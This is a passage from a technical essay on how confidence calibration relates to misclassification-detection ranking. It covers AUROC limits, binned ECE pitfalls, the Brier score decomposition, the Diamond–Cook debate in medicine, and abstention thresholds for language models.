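When AUROC is 1, as in these examples, no correct prediction has the same confidence as an incorrect one, because AUROC gives a tied pair only half credit. The accuracy at each confidence value is therefore either 1 or 0, so the model is perfectly calibrated only if its confidence is 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every error.

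This makes it possible to work out the largest calibration gap, meaning the average difference between confidence and accuracy at each separate confidence value, without bins. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $\bar{c}^+$ the mean confidence of its correct predictions and $\bar{c}^-$ the mean confidence of its errors. Then

$$\text{gap} = a\,(1 - \bar{c}^+) + (1-a)\,\bar{c}^-$$

The term $a(1-\bar{c}^+)$ measures underconfidence on correct predictions, and $(1-a)\bar{c}^-$ measures overconfidence on errors. Perfect ranking means that some value $t$ lies between the two groups, with every error at or below $t$ and every correct prediction at or above it. So $\bar{c}^+ \geq t$ and $\bar{c}^- \leq t$, and

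$$\text{gap} \leq a\,(1-t) + (1-a)\,t \leq \max(a,\ 1-a)$$

The last step holds because the middle expression is an average of $a$ and $1-a$ with weights $1-t$ and $t$. The gap can be arbitrarily close to the limit. If all the model's confidences are just above 0, with those of correct predictions slightly higher than those of errors, the gap is close to $a$. If they are all just below 1, it is close to $1-a$.

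A model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 1 could therefore have a gap of almost 0.9, but only by being extremely underconfident. At an AUROC of 1, overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate, $1-a$, or 0.1 here, because correct predictions cannot be overconfident when their accuracy is 1. The 0.999/0.99 model has a gap of 0.0999, of which 0.099 is overconfidence, so it is about as overconfident as a model with its accuracy can be. Its ECE still looks small because the error rate limits how much overconfidence can add to the gap.

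In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) give a similar example for risk scores, which estimate the probability of an outcome such as reoffending. Their model gives slightly more than 0.5 to everyone with the outcome and slightly less than 0.5 to everyone without it, and they call it "maximally miscalibrated while being perfectly discriminative". The same formula applies, with the share of people who have the outcome in place of $a$. The gap is just under 0.5 whatever that share is, so "maximally" is accurate only when half the people have the outcome. If 90% had it, scores just above 0 would be much further off.

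### The softmax lower limit

Perfect calibration at an AUROC of 1 requires a confidence of 0 for every error, and the usual softmax confidence cannot go that low. The $K$ class probabilities sum to one, so the largest is at least $1/K$. Jaeger and colleagues noted that this lower limit makes it impossible for the largest softmax probability to combine perfect ranking with perfect calibration. A model that makes any errors must then be miscalibrated if its AUROC is 1, and the formula for the gap shows by how much. In the best case, $\bar{c}^+$ is 1 and $\bar{c}^-$ is $1/K$, which gives

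$$\text{gap} \geq \frac{1-a}{K}$$

For a model with 90% accuracy, the minimum gap is 0.05 with two classes, 0.01 with ten and 0.0001 with a thousand. Model B has three classes and is wrong 60% of the time, so its gap would be at least 0.2 even with the best possible softmax values. This limit therefore matters for inaccurate models with few classes but is negligible for a typical ImageNet classifier.

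The lower limit also rules out extreme underconfidence. With two classes, confidence cannot be below 0.5, so a model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 1 can have a gap of at most 0.5 rather than 0.9.

A confidence score can avoid the limit if it does not have to be the largest softmax value. Isotonic regression, for instance, could map the confidence of every error to 0. In a two-class problem, a confidence of 0 in "tumour" means that the answer is certainly "no tumour", so the model should have predicted that instead. If a two-class model has an AUROC of 1, some threshold separates its errors from its correct predictions, and reversing every prediction below that threshold would give a model that is always right. This does not work with more classes, because knowing that a prediction is wrong does not reveal which of the other classes is correct.

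### When ECE is zero

ECE can be 0 for a badly miscalibrated model, depending on the bins. Suppose half of a model's predictions are correct, with a confidence of 0.51, and the other half are incorrect, with a confidence of 0.49. The AUROC is 1. With 15 equal bins, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and contains every prediction. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. With 10 equal bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the correct predictions from the incorrect ones. In each of the two bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.49, so the ECE is 0.49.

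The example is a version of one in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, where Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With predictions of 0.51 and 0.49, the binned calibration error is 0.49 for every even number of bins and 0 for every odd number up to 49. From 51 bins on, the middle bin is too narrow to hold both predictions, so odd numbers also give 0.49.

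This happens because, inside the shared bin, the underconfidence of the correct predictions offsets the overconfidence of the errors before ECE takes the absolute value. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) includes a short proof that, for fixed bins and unlimited data, binned ECE is never larger than the calibration gap measured without bins. More data corrects ECE's tendency to be too high when bins hold few predictions, but it does not prevent this cancellation.

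Cancellation within a bin can also hide confident errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.902 when it is right and 0.882 when it is wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.9, which equals its accuracy. With 15 bins, all the predictions share a bin and the ECE is 0, although the model gives every error an 88% chance of being correct. With 10 bins, the two confidences fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.176.

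It is debatable whether the 0.51/0.49 model is badly miscalibrated at all. Moving each of its confidences by just 0.01 would make them all 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because half the predictions are correct. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, regard the jump from a gap of 0 to one of nearly 0.5 as a defect in the measure, and prefer alternatives that change gradually when the confidences do. Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far, on average, a model's confidences are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. The two approaches give very different results for some of the models here:

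| Confidence when right / wrong | Accuracy | Gap without bins | Distance to nearest calibrated confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 (Model B) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 / 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Model B is only 0.08 away from perfect calibration because giving every prediction a confidence of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated, and its errors already have that confidence. That change would also tie all the confidences and so remove the ranking. The overconfident model has no perfectly calibrated alternative that close. Perfectly calibrated confidences always have a mean equal to the accuracy, and its mean confidence is 0.098 too high, so its confidences must move by at least that much on average. It is therefore miscalibrated whichever definition is used.

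Dependence on the bins may also be less common in practice than the 0.51/0.49 example suggests. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with a version that adds random noise to the logits, which removes the sudden jumps. The two measures gave nearly identical results on image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This is good evidence that the reported values do not depend on where the bin boundaries fall, but weaker evidence against cancellation. Adding noise also blends predictions with similar confidences, so both measures could miss the same fault.

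## Whether good ranking and good calibration are independent

Model B in the investment example ranks its predictions perfectly but assigns the wrong probabilities, while Model A is perfectly calibrated but gives every prediction the same confidence. Because of cases like these, several researchers treat ranking and calibration as unrelated. Jaeger and colleagues describe them as "two independent requirements", and Petersen and colleagues call them "fully orthogonal properties". Petersen and colleagues' example of calibration without ranking is a risk model that gives each person the average rate for their group. They conclude that a measure of one property should not be affected by the other.

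Neither good ranking nor good calibration implies the other, but some combinations of the two are impossible. As the previous section showed, a model can be perfect at both only if every confidence is 0 or 1. Calibration also limits ranking in less extreme cases.

### The AUROC of a calibrated model

If two predictions drawn at random from a calibrated model have confidences $h$ and $l$, with $h > l$, the more confident one is correct with probability $h$ and the other with probability $l$. The chance that only the more confident prediction is correct is $h(1-l)$, and the chance that only the less confident one is correct is $l(1-h)$. The first chance is larger by $h-l$.

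AUROC only counts pairs with one correct and one incorrect prediction. If the model's accuracy is $a$, two random predictions form such a pair with probability $2a(1-a)$. AUROC is the share of these pairs in the right order, and $1-\text{AUROC}$ is the share in the wrong order, with ties split equally. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$2\,\text{AUROC} - 1 = \frac{D}{2a(1-a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{D}{4a(1-a)}$$

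where $D$ is the average of $h-l$, the mean difference between two randomly drawn confidences. For a calibrated model, the distribution of confidences therefore determines AUROC completely, since the accuracy is the mean of the same distribution.

If the confidences are uniform between 0 and 1, two of them differ by 1/3 on average and the accuracy is 1/2, so the AUROC is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. If they are uniform between 0.5 and 1, the mean difference is 1/6 and the accuracy is 3/4, so the AUROC is 13/18.

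| Confidences of a calibrated model | Accuracy | Mean difference $D$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | any | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uniform from 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.685 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.722 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 80% at 1, the rest at 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.160 | 0.944 |
| All 0 or 1 | $a$ | $2a(1-a)$ | 1 |

Two of these models are right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated, yet their AUROCs are 0.685 and 0.944. The model with the higher AUROC has a confidence of 1 on most of its predictions and 0.5 on a small group that contains all its errors. No calibrated two-class model with 90% accuracy can have a higher AUROC, because softmax confidence cannot go below 0.5 with two classes.

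Calibration constrains ranking, so calling the two "fully orthogonal" is too strong. The formula also shows that a calibrated model cannot have an AUROC below 0.5, because $D$ is never negative, and that its AUROC must be above 0.5 if its confidences vary at all. A miscalibrated model can score 0 if it gives every error a higher confidence than every correct prediction.

### The debate in medicine

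*Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) reports that George Diamond published this limit for medical risk models in 1992. If the risks of disease in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model has an AUROC of at most 0.83. This is the 5/6 in the table, with the share of people who develop the disease in place of the accuracy. Mitchell Gail and Ruth Pfeiffer later showed that the limit depends on how risk varies in the population.

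Cook gives two examples for heart disease. In a population with an average ten-year risk of 2.5% and a 99th percentile of 23%, the limit is 0.89. With an average of 10% and a 99th percentile of 40%, it is 0.76. The first limit is higher even though two people's risks differ by less on average, about 0.04 compared with 0.09. In the formula, $a(1-a)$ is small when few people become ill, so a given difference in risk raises the limit more.

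Cook describes this as a trade-off between discrimination and calibration. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, call the idea of a trade-off a "misconception". Their counterexample combines several biomarkers into one score, and it works just as well with a single measurement $y$. Suppose $y$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both healthy and ill people, with a mean of 0 in the healthy and $d$ in the ill. The AUROC of $y$ is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it is 0.76 for $d=1$ and 0.98 for $d=3$. If a share $\eta$ of people are ill, the log-odds of illness are

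$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid y)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid y)} = d\,y - \frac{d^2}{2} + \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

This rises with $y$, so converting $y$ into a perfectly calibrated probability does not change the order of the patients. The AUROC can be anything between 0.5 and 1, depending on $d$, and calibration does not reduce it.

Both calculations are correct. Diamond's limit applies to a particular distribution of calibrated risks, while Chen and colleagues compare the same score before and after calibration. Diamond's result does not imply that improving either ranking or calibration makes the other worse, as the word "trade-off" suggests. A larger $d$ improves the ranking and also pushes the calibrated probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

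The limit still matters for interpreting an AUROC. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people at a time, gave each a risk and drew their outcomes from that risk. The AUROC of these true risks was 0.83 when they were uniformly distributed, as the formula predicts, but 0.67 when their distribution was bell-shaped and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 1. Researchers usually consider an AUROC of 0.67 poor or mediocre, even though every risk score here was correct.

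Van Dalen concludes that a tool which exceeds the limit for its population must have inaccurate risks. That is true only if the population's distribution of risk is fixed. A new blood test might split a group of patients at 25% risk into some at 5% and some at 60%, which would raise both the AUROC and the limit. Cook points out that risk prediction differs from diagnosis, where the patient already either has the disease or does not. Misclassification detection is closer to diagnosis, because once a classifier has labelled a photo, the label is already right or wrong, unless the photo's true class is debatable. A limit calculated from a model's current confidences therefore shows how well those confidences can rank, and a score that uses more information may rank better.

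### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reacts to both ranking and calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split it into parts. Sort the predictions into groups with the same confidence. Group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the predictions, with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. Its outcomes are ones and zeros with mean $a_k$ and variance $a_k(1-a_k)$, so its mean squared error is

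$$(c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first term is the group's miscalibration. The second is the error that would remain if the group's confidence were right. Averaged over all groups, this second term equals the overall variance $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of the group accuracies around $a$. The whole score is therefore

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

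The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution is high when the confidences sort predictions into groups with very different accuracies. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |

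Model B's resolution is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24, which is the maximum possible given its uncertainty. The outcome in these scores is whether the prediction was correct, so they differ from the multiclass Brier scores in the previous section.

Exact recalibration replaces each $c_k$ with $a_k$, which sets reliability to zero and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Model B's entire Brier score comes from miscalibration, so recalibration reduces it to zero. Model A has no miscalibration, so its score stays the same. Recalibration therefore gives Model B the better score, although Model A's was better before.

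Exact recalibration also never lowers AUROC. Suppose two groups of predictions have accuracies $a_1 > a_2$, and we draw one prediction at random from each. The prediction from group 1 is correct and the one from group 2 is wrong with probability $a_1(1-a_2)$. The reverse has a smaller probability, $a_2(1-a_1)$. AUROC is therefore higher when the more accurate group is ranked higher, which is how exact recalibration ranks them. If accuracy already rises with confidence, which Chen and colleagues call the rationality assumption, recalibration does not change the order. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the accuracies from limited data, and errors in the estimates can lower AUROC.

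Ranking is usually harder to repair than calibration. Recalibration needs only the confidences and some labelled examples. But if it adjusts each confidence using only its original value, two predictions that start with the same confidence also end with the same confidence, even if one is right and the other wrong. Ranking the right one higher takes more information, from the input, the model's other outputs or a new model.

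The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The negative log-likelihood is another. Such rules penalise both faults, but the total does not reveal which one a model has. Suppose two models are each right half the time. One has a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The other is calibrated and gives half its predictions 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Both have a Brier score of 0.16:

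$$0.16 - 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 - 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16$$

The first model has an AUROC of 1, and recalibration would lower its Brier score to 0. The second has an AUROC of 0.8, and recalibration cannot lower its score. Petersen and colleagues therefore consider proper scoring rules unsuitable for measuring ranking or calibration alone.

### The same distinction in psychology

Psychologists make the same distinction when they study metacognition, people's judgements of their own knowledge. A student who gives her right answers a confidence of 60% and her wrong ones 50% knows which answers to check, even if her percentages are far off. Galil and colleagues note that psychologists have measured this ability, called resolution, for decades with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which equals $2\,\text{AUROC}-1$. Gamma is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in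 the wrong order, divided by their total. For the ten predictions used earlier, gamma is (21 − 3)/24 = 0.75, which matches an AUROC of 0.875.

Gamma and AUROC are equivalent only when there are no ties, because gamma leaves out tied pairs. After isotonic regression, some pairs of the ten predictions are tied but none are in the wrong order, so gamma is 1 while AUROC is only 0.917.

Resolution in this sense differs slightly from the resolution term in the Brier score. A student who was always more confident in her wrong answers than in her right ones would have a gamma of −1, but her resolution in Murphy's partition would be as high as possible because her confidence would still separate right answers from wrong ones. Petersen and colleagues list refinement, sharpness and separation as other names for the same or closely related ideas, so it helps to check which formula a paper uses.

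### Claims that one affects the other

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021) argue for a direct link between calibration and ranking. In *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, they derive a linear relation in which a higher AUROC means a lower ECE, assuming that the model is overconfident and that ECE uses a single bin. Under these assumptions, ECE is the mean confidence minus the accuracy, a formula that does not include AUROC.

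AUROC appears in their formula because they replace the accuracy with

$$a(1-a)(2\,\text{AUROC}-1) + \tfrac12$$

This expression is the accuracy of a detector that sorts predictions into "correct" and "incorrect", averaged over randomly chosen thresholds, rather than the accuracy of the model itself. Model B has a mean confidence of 0.48 and an accuracy of 0.4, so it is overconfident on average and its one-bin ECE is 0.08. The expression gives 0.74 instead of 0.4, which makes the ECE −0.26, but ECE cannot be negative. Methods that improve ranking may well improve calibration too, but this derivation is no reason to expect it.

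Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, argue for a link in the opposite direction. They study vision-language models, which match images with text, and conclude that standard calibration "inherently impairs" the detection of errors. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A detector accepts predictions above some confidence threshold as correct and flags the rest as errors. It works well if the accepted predictions are mostly right and the flagged ones mostly wrong.
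2. In any range of confidence, the share of correct predictions is the average height of the reliability curve, weighted by how many predictions have each confidence.
3. A calibrated model's reliability curve is the diagonal. The share of correct predictions among those it accepts therefore equals their mean confidence, and the share of errors among those it flags equals one minus their mean confidence.
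4. Both shares can be 1 only if every accepted prediction has a confidence of 1 and every flagged one has a confidence of 0. Real confidences are spread out in between.
5. Calibration therefore limits how well a model can detect its errors.

The mathematics is right. If a calibrated model's confidences are uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, only 75% of the accepted predictions are correct and only 75% of the flagged ones are wrong. This is the limit Diamond found, expressed as precision. But it applies to calibrated confidences that are spread out, and it does not show that calibrating a model makes its ranking worse.

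Huang and colleagues propose replacing the diagonal with an S-shaped target curve. With their recommended setting, predictions with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct 88% of the time, and those with a confidence of 0.4 should be correct 12% of the time. They prove that this curve gives better precision than the diagonal at high thresholds for accepting predictions and at low thresholds for flagging them. The proof assumes the same distribution of confidences for both curves, so it in effect compares two different models, one of which has more informative confidences from the start. Recalibrating a single model changes the distribution as well as the curve.

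In the most extreme case, every prediction with confidence above 0.5 is correct and every prediction with confidence below 0.5 is wrong. Recalibrating the model moves these confidences to 1 and 0, which makes it perfectly calibrated and leaves its AUROC at 1.

Relabelling confidences can also make any calibrated model miscalibrated. If 0.88 becomes 0.6, 0.12 becomes 0.4, and the other confidences follow the same S-shaped curve, the model matches the target exactly. Its AUROC doesn't change, because the relabelling is strictly increasing. At a threshold of 0.6, its accepted predictions are more accurate than before, but only because it accepts fewer of them.

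### The CLIP experiment

Huang and colleagues tested their method on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat". They trained a small network on 16 labelled images per class to predict a separate temperature for each image. The network uses CLIP's logits and its representations of the image and the predicted class name. They compared the result with unmodified CLIP and with FeatureClipping, a recent calibration method. They also trained a version without the S-shaped target, using only a loss that rewards high confidence on correct predictions and evenly spread probabilities on wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for detecting misclassifications.

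| Dataset | CLIP | FeatureClipping | Network without S-shaped target | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.802 |
| Flowers102 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.778 | 0.788 |
| RESICS45 (aerial scenes) | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.808 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
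| Average | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.827 | 0.835 |

FeatureClipping, a calibration method, raised AUROC on four datasets and lowered it on two. Huang and colleagues interpret the small average gain as confirmation of their theorem. The gain's size does show that FeatureClipping does little to improve ranking, but if calibration inherently impaired ranking, the average should have fallen.

Another of their comparisons seems to support their claim better. On classes left out of the training data, a calibration method called DOR had a lower AUROC than unmodified CLIP on all six datasets, by 0.002 to 0.016. However, DOR builds on a version of CLIP with retrained text prompts. Retraining the prompts can change the predictions themselves, so the drop may not come from calibration.

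Their method improved AUROC on every dataset, which was possible because it does not depend on the confidence alone. Suppose there are two classes, and the predicted class's logit leads by 2 on one image and by 1.5 on another, giving confidences of 0.88 and 0.82. If the network multiplies the first image's logits by 0.5 and the second's by 1.5, the leads become 1 and 2.25 and the confidences become 0.73 and 0.90. This reverses the order, which a single temperature can never do with two classes. The predicted classes stay the same, so AUROC is computed over the same errors as for unmodified CLIP. On all six datasets, the network gave correct predictions a larger multiplier on average than wrong ones.

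Most of the improvement seems to come from this extra information and from training on correctness, since the version without the S-shaped target already achieved about 85% of the average gain. The result also suggests that ranking isn't always hard to repair. The network has fewer than 21,000 parameters and trained in under a minute, so the repair can take little compute when the model's internal representations contain information that its confidence doesn't reflect.

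The gain depended heavily on having labelled examples of the classes being tested. On classes left out of training, the full method raised AUROC by only 0.005 on average, compared with 0.056 in the main experiment. The network had probably learned which classes CLIP tends to confuse. Huang and colleagues observe that CLIP's errors cluster around certain class names, and learning those clusters is little help with classes that were not in the training data.

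## Which decisions need correct probabilities and which need only the order

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a user who selects predictions by confidence needs only a good ranking, unless the selection relies on the confidence values themselves. For example, a hospital might want to send 20% of its scans to a radiologist, or to keep errors among the remaining scans below 5%. It can find a cut-off for either goal using a validation set (labelled examples set aside for such choices), without needing calibrated confidence values.

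### Cut-offs chosen on validation data

Rescaling the confidences with a strictly increasing function, as in the squeezed scale used earlier, changes the right cut-off but not which predictions pass it. The user can find the right cut-off on either scale from validation data.

A cut-off can also meet its target on validation data by luck. Jaeger and colleagues therefore use selection under guaranteed risk, an algorithm by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv. The user chooses a target error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$. The algorithm looks for the cut-off that accepts the most predictions while keeping the chance of a true error rate above $r^*$ below $\delta$. Suppose a cut-off accepts 600 validation images and 72 of them, or 12%, are wrong. If the true error rate were 14.4% or more, 72 or fewer errors would occur at most 5% of the time. If this were the only cut-off tried, it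 would pass for a target of 15% and a $\delta$ of 0.05. The algorithm requires a larger margin because it tries several cut-offs, which raises the chance that one of them meets the target by luck.

Jaeger and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 0.15. Their confidence score came from ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability a classifier assigns to the true class. On ordinary test images, the error rate among accepted predictions stayed below the target or exceeded it by a negligible amount. They ask what guarantee a practitioner could derive from an ECE of 0.11 instead. That guarantee is weak, because all of the calibration error could fall on the accepted predictions. If those were half of all predictions, their error rate could be 22 percentage points higher than their confidences imply.

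The same cut-offs gave a weaker guarantee on corrupted images. As the corruption grew stronger, the error rate rose above the target, first for the cut-offs with a larger $\delta$, which had left less margin. A small $\delta$ therefore gives some protection against mild corruption, although it is meant only to allow for an unlucky draw of validation images. Calibration measured on clean images may not hold on corrupted ones either.

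### A fixed review budget

Some users don't even need a validation set. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, study a model that labels online comments as toxic or not, with human moderators who can check only a fixed share $\alpha$ of them. The moderators receive the comments with the highest review scores, for instance those whose toxicity probability is closest to 0.5. If the moderators are always right, as Kivlichan and colleagues assume, the accuracy of the whole system is

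$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{Acc} + \alpha \times \text{RE}(\alpha)$$

where Acc is the model's own accuracy and RE, the review efficiency, is the share of reviewed comments that the model had labelled wrongly. Suppose moderators check 100 of 1,000 comments. If the model is 90% accurate and 30 of the 100 are errors, the combined accuracy is 93%. A model with 89% accuracy that sends them 50 errors reaches 94%, so the less accurate model can be the better choice.

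Confidence values do not appear in the formula, and applying a strictly increasing function to the review scores sends the same comments to the moderators. The overconfident model from the earlier examples ranks perfectly and is right 90% of the time, so with a 10% review budget it would reach a combined accuracy of 100%. The function has to apply to the review score itself, because adding a constant to every toxicity logit could change which comments the moderators see, just as it reordered the tumour scans.

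In experiments by Kivlichan and colleagues, the Brier score did not correlate well with the performance of the combined system. One reason they give is that the system uses uncertainty only to rank comments, and the Brier score measures the quality of that ranking indirectly. But the order is not enough to decide how large the budget should be, because another moderator is worth hiring only if enough errors remain further down the list, and you can't tell from the order how many there are.

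### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 0.75, so the best rule is to answer above 0.75 and abstain below it. The table shows the results of applying this rule to the confidences of three of the earlier models. The last column gives the best average score any cut-off on the same confidences could achieve.

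| Model | Confidence when right / wrong | Accuracy | Questions answered | Score per question | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 | all | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.40 | none | 0 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident model | 0.999 / 0.99 | 0.90 | all | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Model B and the overconfident model both have an AUROC of 1, but both lose points because their probabilities are wrong. The overconfident model scores no better than a model with the same accuracy that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Recalibrating on labelled data would fix both models by moving their confidences to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Using validation data to choose a cut-off, such as 0.5 for Model B and 0.995 for the overconfident model, would work equally well.

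With a penalty of $L$ points, the threshold is $L/(1+L)$. The overconfident model's confidences lead to the right decisions only for penalties between 99 and 999. At a penalty of 50, it would still answer everything and average −4.1 points.

The rule is a version of one that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct prediction and $c$ to rejecting an input, so it is best to reject when the probability of being correct is below $1-c$. In the test, an error loses 4 points and abstaining loses 1 compared with a correct answer, so $c$ is 1/4 and the threshold is 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If $c$ is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

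Choosing a cut-off on validation data is therefore a limited form of calibration. It finds the confidence at which accuracy crosses 0.75 and ignores the other confidence values. The best cut-off depends on the accuracy of predictions near it, not the average accuracy of everything above it. For the ten predictions, the lowest cut-off at which at least 75% of accepted predictions are correct is 0.60. It accepts six correct predictions and two errors, and scores 0. Accepting only the top four predictions scores higher, with 4 points, because the next four are only 50% accurate and lose a point each on average. So a guarantee that at most 25% of accepted predictions are wrong would be the wrong target for this test.

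### Confidence targets in test questions

Most tests of language models score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", which rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. The instructions would be to answer only if more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The suggested targets include 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At 0.75, the formula gives the 3-point penalty used above. The paper lists this penalty as 2, but the later journal version has 3.

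Under this proposal, the model has to answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds the target, which the paper calls behavioural calibration. It doesn't have to state a probability, but a good ranking is not enough, because the model also has to identify where in the ranking each target falls.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, tested the idea on 4,326 short factual questions with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the target rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that had correct probabilities and followed the rule would answer only when its expected score was positive, so its overall expected score could not be negative. These models either had incorrect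 probabilities or did not apply the target properly.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations using 12 versions of small open models. At a target of 0.75, all 12 scored below zero on 1,000 short-answer questions. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it strictly. Better calibration would not help a model that makes so little use of the probability it is given.

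Some larger models behave differently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstains more as the stated threshold rises. Without a stated threshold, it is more likely to abstain than answer when its confidence is below about 39%. If that confidence were calibrated, this cutoff would suit a penalty of about 0.63 points.

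Another option is to ask the model for its confidence and let a separate program apply the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, did this for ten models whose abstention rates had hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the external threshold improved every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more. Scores rescaled for the size of the penalty rose from −0.688 to −0.004 for GPT-5-nano and from −0.775 to −0.462 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

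All ten scores were still negative. Wang and colleagues call the external threshold the optimal policy, but it is optimal only if the stated confidences are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 0.85 and had an ECE of 0.73. The result supports taking the decision away from the model, but it also shows how much wrong probabilities can lower scores when a fixed formula uses them.

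### Other uses that depend on the values

The costs of errors and rejections often vary from case to case. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection depends on the input. If there are only a few levels of cost, a user can choose a cut-off for each on validation data. If there are many, calibrated probabilities are easier to use, because the user can calculate the right cut-off for any cost. If the ranking is perfect, the user needs neither calibrated probabilities nor several cut-offs, because a cut-off that separates all the errors from all the correct predictions is best whatever an error costs.

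A review queue can also need correct probabilities when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose one prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cause a loss of 10, while another has a 30% chance and an error would cause a loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.6, so a reviewer should see the first prediction first. If the model reports confidences of 0.99 and 0.9 instead of the correct 0.9 and 0.7, the order of the confidences is unchanged, but the calculated losses become 0.1 and 0.2 and the second prediction moves ahead.

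Comparing confidences from different models requires a common scale. If a system uses the answer of the more confident model, it will always choose the overconfident model's answer over Model B's, because even the overconfident model's errors have a confidence of 0.99. The system would be right 90% of the time. If the two models' errors are independent, at least one model is right on 94% of questions, and recalibrating both would let the system choose the right answer on all of them.

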